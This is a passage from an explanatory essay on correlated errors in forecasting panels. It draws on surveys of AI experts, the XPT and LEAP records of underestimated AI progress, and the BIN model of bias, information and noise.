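| None | 0 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two judges who have read entirely different reports still make very similar errors if the reports contain similar errors. When a judge averages across reports, most of what is peculiar to each one cancels out, but what they all get wrong remains. Reading more reports therefore makes each judge more accurate but also more like the others. An organiser who checks only whether panellists use different sources would miss this similarity in their errors.

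Newspapers are a good example. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of two papers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. The numbers of deaths they reported from each of 41 causes had a correlation of 0.97. Both wrote a lot about violent deaths and little about illness. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease.

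Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, had much the same bias when they estimated how many people died of each cause. They estimated that homicide killed nearly four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes actually killed about twice as many as homicide. Among equally common causes, people gave higher estimates for those that the newspapers covered more, with correlations of 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues warn that the newspapers may have been following their readers' interests instead of shaping them. Either way, a panel of readers from both coasts would have been less diverse than it looked.

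Everyone in that study had heard of diabetes, so their shared error was in how they weighed it. A common history can also cause outright omissions. In 1962 research quoted by Slovic and colleagues, Kates found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they should worry about, and had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe all share a history in which none has occurred. AI models on a panel may be even more alike, because they learned from much of the same text.

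### Concepts that experts never learned

Experts choose many of their sources according to their training, and a field may never teach an idea that matters for the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts on how well they knew some terms from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning. About two thirds were academics and 9% were safety researchers. The table gives the share who had at most heard of a safety term.

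| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to evaluate and control AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

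According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Many were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms. For example, 41% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

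The influence could easily run the other way. Somebody who expects AI to remain a harmless tool has little reason to read about how to oversee systems more capable than people. Safety researchers need the terms for their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics. Field's correlation pools safety researchers with everyone else, so this small group may account for much of it.

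Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Some passages presented arguments about the dangers of advanced technology, while one was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main reason for low concern, one would expect a larger change. But the test was weak, because each person read only one short text and only 87 people remained by the final third of the survey.

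People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The survey therefore can't establish how many experts were missing the consideration itself.

Safety researchers may have gaps of their own. In Field's survey, they knew slightly less about machine learning than the other experts. Field didn't test anyone's knowledge of economics or institutions, but a gap there is just as plausible. A panel of safety researchers might overlook how liability law or the cost of adopting new systems could slow deployment, and so overestimate the risk. It might also overlook harms that don't fit the usual scenarios. One respondent thought the top misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, and said it could instead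 come from slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

Who is invited therefore affects what a panel is likely to miss. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. People already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer, in which case the terms are even less familiar in the wider field than the table suggests.

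### Seeing other people's answers

Even a varied panel can lose some of its variety once its members see one another's estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, factual questions about geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw the group's average or everyone's individual answers, and others saw neither. Among those who saw this information, answers became more similar and confidence rose, but the groups' collective estimates did not become more accurate.

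Farrell replied in the same year that the individual students had become more accurate. Both findings would hold, for example, if everyone on the earlier panel of ten judges, with a shared error of 15 points and noise of 20, moved halfway towards the average.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of the answers | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| Typical error of one judge | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| Typical error of the panel's mean | 16.3 | 16.3 |

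Each judge benefits from the others' answers, but the mean doesn't change. A reader who sees only the second round would find the judges agreeing twice as closely and might trust the panel more, even though its estimate is no better.

The mean can improve if the people who know more also change their answers less. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports this pattern in networks where everyone had equal influence. In networks with one person at the centre, the group tended to follow that person, right or wrong. None of this helps when nobody knows a consideration, because then nobody has a good reason to keep their answer.

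Moving towards the group's average helps only slowly when a few people do know the consideration. In the earlier panel of 100, where five members knew a consideration worth 15 points, the mean was 14.25 points off. If those five never change their answers and the other 95 move halfway towards the average in every round, the mean is still about 11 points off after ten rounds. The five would help far more by explaining their reasons.

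Seeing other people's conclusions can make a group less likely to use reasons that only some members know. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments from 2010 in which Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave people a hidden-profile problem and invented preferences of other group members. Of those who saw the preferences, 28% found the best option, even when one of the invented members favoured it, compared with 61% of those who saw none. Among face-to-face groups, 7% succeeded when members began by stating their preferences and 40% when they exchanged facts first. Showing a Delphi panel the group's estimates before its members have exchanged reasons may therefore make a missing consideration harder to find.

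## What resolved AI forecasts show

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show how often members of AI panels make the same errors, which experiments on car faults and student elections can't do. No forecast of an AI catastrophe this century has resolved yet, so the evidence comes from forecasts of AI progress, which the same panels often make alongside their risk estimates.

### The 2022 tournament

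The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part, and 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The participants had many chances to pick up each other's errors. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, they first answered alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone answered again.

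Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

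| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

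Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These algorithms were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain from cancelling independent noise. The median didn't beat trend extrapolation, though there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm.

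The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy on 38 questions, most of them not about AI, is a noisy measure of skill, so the institute might have missed a real connection. Even a perfect measure of skill would only have compared the participants with each other, so it could not have revealed a consideration about catastrophe that all of them had missed.

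### Forecasts that events overtook

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, has forecast AI progress since mid-2025. Many of its forecasts are for 2030 or later, but some are already known to be too low, because record scores have passed them and can't fall.

One example is FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, up from 19% at the time of the survey, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. According to Todd, a panel member, AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

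Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (Todd gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, 53%.) A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that all four had missed. This is a good reason not to read much into the size of the jump, but the forecast for 2026 was still too low.

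METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year and considered that on track in October.

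The largest misses concern research mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers a similar question in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. In October 2026 he wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium problem the month before, 28 years ahead of that date, though formal validation could take several years.

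### Forecasts that were about right or too high

A self-selected group of AI enthusiasts did much better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with what happened. In the table, RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests hacking and OSWorld tests everyday computer use. Revenue is the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

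| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

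Two median forecasts were almost exactly right and two were too high. The respondents weren't a typical group, since three quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something like human extinction. But the half who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than the rest.

The respondents' success on FrontierMath was partly luck in timing. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's score of 24% had already passed the earlier respondents' median for the end of 2025. The announcement reversed the direction of the group's error, and those who answered after it ended up slightly too high.

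*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. For instance, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

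But the scenario described what its authors thought most likely, which isn't the same as their median forecast, and AI has since moved ahead of it on one measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario. The result surprised them enough that they shortened their own timelines.

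AI researchers have had successes too. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits the 352 experts in AI Impacts' 2016 survey with predicting an AI revolution that nobody else foresaw. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The XPT's forecasters expected too little of AI but too much of two climate technologies, which rules out general pessimism about technology as the explanation for their AI forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

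### How many separate tests the forecasters failed

If the four AI outcomes in the XPT had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have given all four together a chance of

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. Bad luck on that scale is hard to believe in. But a model that reasons better will probably improve on all four tests. In the extreme case, any world in which AI wins Olympiad gold by mid-2025 also has the three high benchmark scores. The chance of all four outcomes is then simply that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or one in 43. For the experts, the chance rises from one in 500 to one in 12. The forecasters would have had one unpleasant surprise, which four questions recorded.

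The same reasoning gives a rough exchange rate between related and unrelated questions. Suppose a panel's errors on n questions each have variance v, and the errors on any two questions have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(nv + n(n − 1)ρv) / n² = v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For unrelated questions it would be v divided by their number. The n related questions are therefore worth

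n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones.

| Questions asked | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

If the correlation ρ between a panel's forecasting errors on different benchmarks is 0.8, a hundred benchmarks test the panel hardly better than four do. Epoch AI notes that models which do well on one of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to do well on the others, perhaps because all five reflect one general capability. But correlated scores don't establish how correlated the forecasting errors are. The respondents overshot on SWE-bench Verified and undershot on Cybench, so their errors can't have been perfectly correlated.

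Even a long list of underestimates could come from randomness in the outcomes, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Respondents to the 2025 survey could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. If the ranges had been the right width and respondents' errors had been unrelated, all three figures would probably have been within about eight percentage points of 80%. Something clearly affected most respondents' revenue forecasts at once, but these percentages can't show whether respondents overlooked a reason for fast growth or the growth was a fluke.

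This ambiguity leaves room to doubt that forecasters have a problem with AI at all. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI's progress every year. As recently as summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Alexander also notes that some experts don't agree there is a problem.

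The doubters have a reasonable case. Suppose good forecasters correctly gave a 10% chance to a period of unusually fast progress. If that period arrives, almost all their AI forecasts will turn out too low, even though their reasoning was sound. A critic who counts each miss as a separate failure is then counting the same unlucky outcome many times.

Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain away than a single error. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his results, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, with the true scores far out in the upper tail of their predictions. The XPT participants also underestimated MATH. LEAP's experts then underestimated progress in 2025,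 and by May 2026 METR's record had almost reached their new forecast for the end of the year. A fast trend can last for years, but forecasters who have seen it can include it in their next forecast. Good forecasters will still make errors, but the direction of one year's error should not be predictable from the previous year's.

Other people also did better with much the same public information. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of the year. In August, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and was still more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. Part of the gap between the two surveys may be due to their different starting points, since AI Digest gave 24%, from OpenAI's own test of o3, and LEAP gave 19%. AI Digest's respondents may also have been lucky, since an Epoch AI researcher with equally good reasons expected a score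 well above 50% and was wrong. Even so, the repeated misses and the better forecasts elsewhere make it likely that superforecasters and LEAP's experts shared an error about the pace of AI, though probably a smaller one than the number of failed forecasts suggests.

### Whether they missed the trend or discounted it

Forecasters who shared an error about the pace of progress may never have thought of extending the trend, which is an omission, or they may have known the trend and given it too little weight. Showing them the extended trend could have corrected the omission, but forecasters who doubted the trend would last needed better reasons to believe it would.

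Epoch AI read the rationales of the few dozen respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, which were 20 points too low at the median. Some stressed how hard the benchmark was and didn't extend the existing trend. Others argued that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test, because these would suggest a capacity for cyberattacks and attract scrutiny. This second group gave too much weight to a consideration that many people would miss, and a panel unaware of it would have made a better forecast.

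Some forecasters also overlooked relevant facts. A model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, and Epoch AI thinks few people knew this at the time. People who expected slow progress thought that models would have to handle images of the screen, which were difficult for language models. On RE-Bench, some respondents predicted average scores above 1.82, apparently without noticing that the survey's background information implied a maximum of 1.82. That omission wasn't shared, and the median forecast was almost exactly right.

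The outcome for revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, and the gap came from two errors. The questionnaire gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on old data for OpenAI, when the right figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have produced about $21.8 billion from the right starting figure. In ratio terms, the out-of-date figure therefore accounts for almost half of the error, and everyone who relied on the questionnaire received it. The rest came from the growth rate. Many respondents who explained their answers had extended a trend of doubling or tripling each year, but growth sped up and revenue increased by a factor of 4.8.

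Todd describes making both kinds of error. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or revert to the older, slower rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. He knew about the faster trend but gave it too little weight, though hedging was sensible at the time. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Starting from a benchmark score of 2%, adding two points per period gives 10% after four periods, while doubling the score each period gives 32%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

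He misjudged mathematics for another reason. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having original insights. Many people expected the same gap, and forecasters could hardly have tested for it before models began to solve open problems.

LEAP's members also knew the argument for fast progress. One expert quoted by Murphy and colleagues called the rapid scenario "unhinged", and another didn't think the past two and a half years justified expecting rapid progress over the next five. Others wrote about bottlenecks, tasks that AI can't yet do and that would hold back everything else. Some pointed to company leaders' failed predictions, but Todd finds that these leaders were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. When they promised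 something within six months, a forecaster who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

The forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest that the discounting happened in the later years, with the panel expecting rapid growth to the end of 2026 and then a sharp slowdown. The forecast rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would require the record to double about every seven months. But the median expert did not expect it to reach 8 hours until 2030, which is little more than one further doubling in three or four years. The median superforecaster expected it to reach 8 hours in 2028. These medians come from separate questions, so no single expert need have believed both the 2026 and the 2030 forecasts.

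Only a minority of respondents explain their forecasts, and those who do may differ from the rest. On revenue, 33 of 317 gave explanations, and most were vague about which trend they had extended. Their explanations suggest mainly that they weighed the evidence wrongly in the same way, with a few omissions about particular benchmarks, so showing them another graph of past progress would probably have changed little.

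### What errors about capabilities imply about risk

If panels expect AI to progress too slowly, do they also underestimate the risk of catastrophe? An estimate of risk combines the chance of each speed of progress with the chance of catastrophe at that speed:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(speed) × P(catastrophe given that speed)

The record of resolved forecasts bears mostly on the first factor. LEAP's figures give a rough measure of how much that factor matters. In 2025 the average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. With those probabilities, LEAP's 2026 estimates of the risk by 2100 (2% under slow progress, 10% under rapid progress and 5% overall) imply a risk of about 4.4% under moderate progress.

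| Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 28%, 49%, 23% (LEAP, 2025) | 5.0% |
| 5%, 35%, 60% | 7.6% |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 10% |

The calculation is only a rough guide because it mixes means with medians and combines two surveys a year apart. But by the experts' own judgment, certainty of rapid progress would at most double their risk estimate, unless progress were even faster than in the rapid scenario. Anyone who thinks the true risk is 30% must believe that the experts are also wrong about what happens once AI becomes that capable, and their FrontierMath forecasts provide little evidence either way.

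Asking about the second factor separately would help. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated what would follow if AI achieved certain results. For example, they estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Someone who doubts that AI will match them by then can still give a high probability, so the question separates disagreement about capabilities from disagreement about their consequences.

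A few resolved questions concern danger more directly than benchmarks do. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. Many respondents had considered whether a model could help an expert devise a novel threat, and rightly doubted it. But the rating would also rise if a model gave enough help to people with only basic training, and forecasters underestimated that possibility. They shared an error about a route to harm, though helping someone make a weapon is still far from causing a catastrophe.

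The same respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. If a panel counts on public alarm to bring in protective rules, as some LEAP members did with warning events, a similar error would lead it to underestimate the risk. A panel could also overestimate the risk if it corrected its benchmark forecasts and then assumed that real-world capability had grown just as fast. Benchmark tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike most real work, so Epoch AI warns against reading high scores as proof that AI can automate AI research.

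Skill at forecasting capabilities may not carry over to these social questions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, claim by claim. The technical predictions held up, including those about chatbots, models that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024. The political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly didn't. Nardo argues that those areas will increasingly determine how AI turns out, so a good record of forecasting capabilities will become less useful.

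Forecasts of risk are also harder to score than forecasts of benchmark results, which are numbers. Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that "existential risk" can mean human extinction or the loss of much of humanity's potential. The forecaster Misha Yagudin told him of at least five definitions of human-level AI. The XPT avoided this problem in one question, which had forecasters estimate the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. When that question and others resolve in 2030, the institute will check again whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about existential risk.

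## Measuring shared error in panels of people

When enough of a panel's questions have resolved, researchers can estimate how much of the error its members share. They usually start with ρ, the correlation between two judges' errors across questions. The formula that converts related questions into unrelated ones also works for judges. It gives the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's:

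effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so no panel can be worth more than 1/ρ independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that they tend to be very low.

The judges in the earlier example had a shared error of 15 points and noise of 20. If the shared error is upwards on some questions and downwards on others, two judges' errors have a covariance of 15² = 225, and each judge's errors have a variance of 225 + 400 = 625, so the correlation ρ is 225 / 625 = 0.36. A hundred of these judges are worth 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.36), or 2.7 independent ones, and a million would be worth 2.8.

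*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of ρ for human forecasters. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found an average ρ of 0.39 in 40 panels of experts who estimated quantities in their own fields. The last row of the table uses that average, and 339 is the size of LEAP's expert panel.

| Correlation ρ | 10 judges are worth | 339 judges are worth | Ceiling |
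|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) describes 28 models that forecast COVID-19. If their errors had been independent, averaging would have removed more than 96% of the error variance, but the observed improvement was 34%. Correlation alone would explain this if the average correlation between the models' errors (ρ) were about 0.65, which would make the 28 models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Most of the models were probably biased as well, so ρ may have been lower.

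Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, apply the effective number to AI judges and warn that it describes only the variance of the average. An effective number of three doesn't mean that all but three judges can be dropped, and it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Correlation also measures only how each judge's errors vary around that judge's own average error, so it doesn't detect a constant error. If every judge were 15 points too low on every question, ρ could still be zero, and the formula would then give 100 judges an effective number of 100.

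Whether correlated errors hurt a panel depends on what the panel is for. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give the example of two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If these beliefs belong to two reviewers and a safety team needs only one of them to notice a danger, the team fails 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% when they always err together. If the team needs both reviewers to be right, shared errors help, reducing the failure rate from 36% to 20%. In three sets of human judgments, Beaumaster and Schrater found that accurate people were right less often when others were wrong than independent errors would imply.

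### Why yes-or-no questions exaggerate the correlation

Most forecasting questions about AI risk have yes-or-no outcomes, and for these the raw correlation of errors can be badly misleading. Imagine two people who forecast fair coin tosses. Each one's answers centre on 50%, with independent noise of 10 points. Neither has overlooked anything, because there is nothing to know. If a forecaster's noise is e and the outcome o is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the error is

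0.5 + e − o

The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and is the same for both forecasters, so their errors have a covariance of 0.25. Each forecaster's noise adds 0.01 to the variance of their own errors. The correlation is therefore 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. According to the formula, even a million such forecasters would be worth only 1.04 judges. Yet averaging ten of their forecasts would cut the noise from 10 points to about 3.

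Outcome randomness also inflates the raw correlation when events are partly predictable. For events with a 30% chance, it adds 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, to both the covariance and the variance. Judges who have independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points and no shared error would have a raw correlation of 0.21/0.25, or 0.84. Adding a shared error with a standard deviation of 15 points would raise it only to 0.2325/0.2725, or 0.85, even though the true value of ρ rises from 0 to 0.36.

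Spiro's study is a real example. Three AI models answered 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models work as a single oracle with some noise. But some of the correlation must come from chance in the outcomes, and the human forecasters on the same site provide a limit on how much. Their combined forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, which includes both outcome randomness and whatever the humans got wrong, so outcome randomness can't have been larger than that. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.162 and an average covariance of about 0.125. Subtracting the largest possible allowance for chance gives

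(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.162 − 0.084) ≈ 0.53

The models' true correlation is therefore probably between 0.53 and 0.77. They share a lot of error, but Spiro's comparison with the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 is fair only if the human figures come from questions whose outcomes depended as much on chance.

### Separating bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents the BIN model, a statistical model that allows for chance outcomes and splits forecasters' error into the three parts in the title. The paper illustrates these parts with coin tosses. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads, which is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These answers vary with the outcome, so the variation is information. A forecaster who mistakenly relies on an unrelated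 toss will also say 50% or 0%, but that variation is all noise. A forecaster who sees the right toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 60% or 0%. Those answers average 30% rather than 25%, so this forecaster has an upward bias.

The inputs are the forecasters' probabilities on many yes-or-no questions and the outcomes of those questions. The model supposes that an event happens if a hidden total Z*, the sum of everything that bears on the event, is above zero. Each forecaster bases a probability on Z, an imperfect reading of that total. With Z* scaled to have a variance of 1, the parts are

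bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Information ranges from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing relevant to 1 for one who knows everything, including what chance will do.

To estimate these quantities, Satopää and colleagues assume that Z and Z* follow normal distributions and that the members of a group are interchangeable, so the results describe groups and not individuals. They also assume that questions are independent and come from the same distribution, and that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Otherwise forecasters would correct for both, and researchers could not estimate either from their answers.

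The researchers applied the model to geopolitical forecasting tournaments that a U.S. intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The table compares superforecasters with ordinary teams trained in probability on 140 questions, using forecasts made 30 days before each outcome.

| | Trained teams | Superforecasters | Perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Information | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1 |
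| Noise | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0 |

On these questions, "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 20% of the time. The estimates imply that members of the trained teams assigned change an average probability of about 32%, compared with about 21% for superforecasters. Lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for 30% and better information for the rest. The evidence that superforecasters were less noisy is very strong, but under the model, the probability that they were less biased than the trained teams is only 73%. Satopää and colleagues suggest that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to unusual skill at interpreting the news.

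Superforecasters may be less useful for finding a missing consideration than their record suggests, because much of their measured skill lies in making fewer random errors, which averaging would partly remove from an ordinary panel anyway. They also had more information than the other forecasters, but the questions were about elections, treaties and markets, where things mostly stayed as they were. Their success on those questions doesn't establish that they would be unbiased about a fast-changing technology.

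Shared error can appear in any of the BIN model's three parts, which are bias, information and noise. The model counts as noise any variation unrelated to the outcome, including variation that forecasters have in common. If they all misread the same news story, averaging their forecasts can't remove the resulting noise. A shared omission usually lowers the whole group's information, and it also appears as bias if it pushes answers in the same direction on most questions.

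All of this depends on resolved questions. A group whose average answer is 30% is biased upwards if such events happen 20% of the time and downwards if they happen 40% of the time. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, explain that a single unresolved question gives no estimate of bias and only a lower limit on noise, because extreme disagreement is impossible without noise. The 2021 comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions each, while the XPT has produced four resolved questions about AI.

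Adding more AI questions would help only to a limited extent, because they are so closely related. In the geopolitical tournaments, by contrast, the average correlation between forecasts on different questions was only 0.12. Satopää and colleagues found that the model still worked with moderately dependent questions, but they say that strongly dependent ones, such as macroeconomic forecasts, would need an adapted version. Questions about AI benchmarks probably would too.

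### Pushing an average away from 50%

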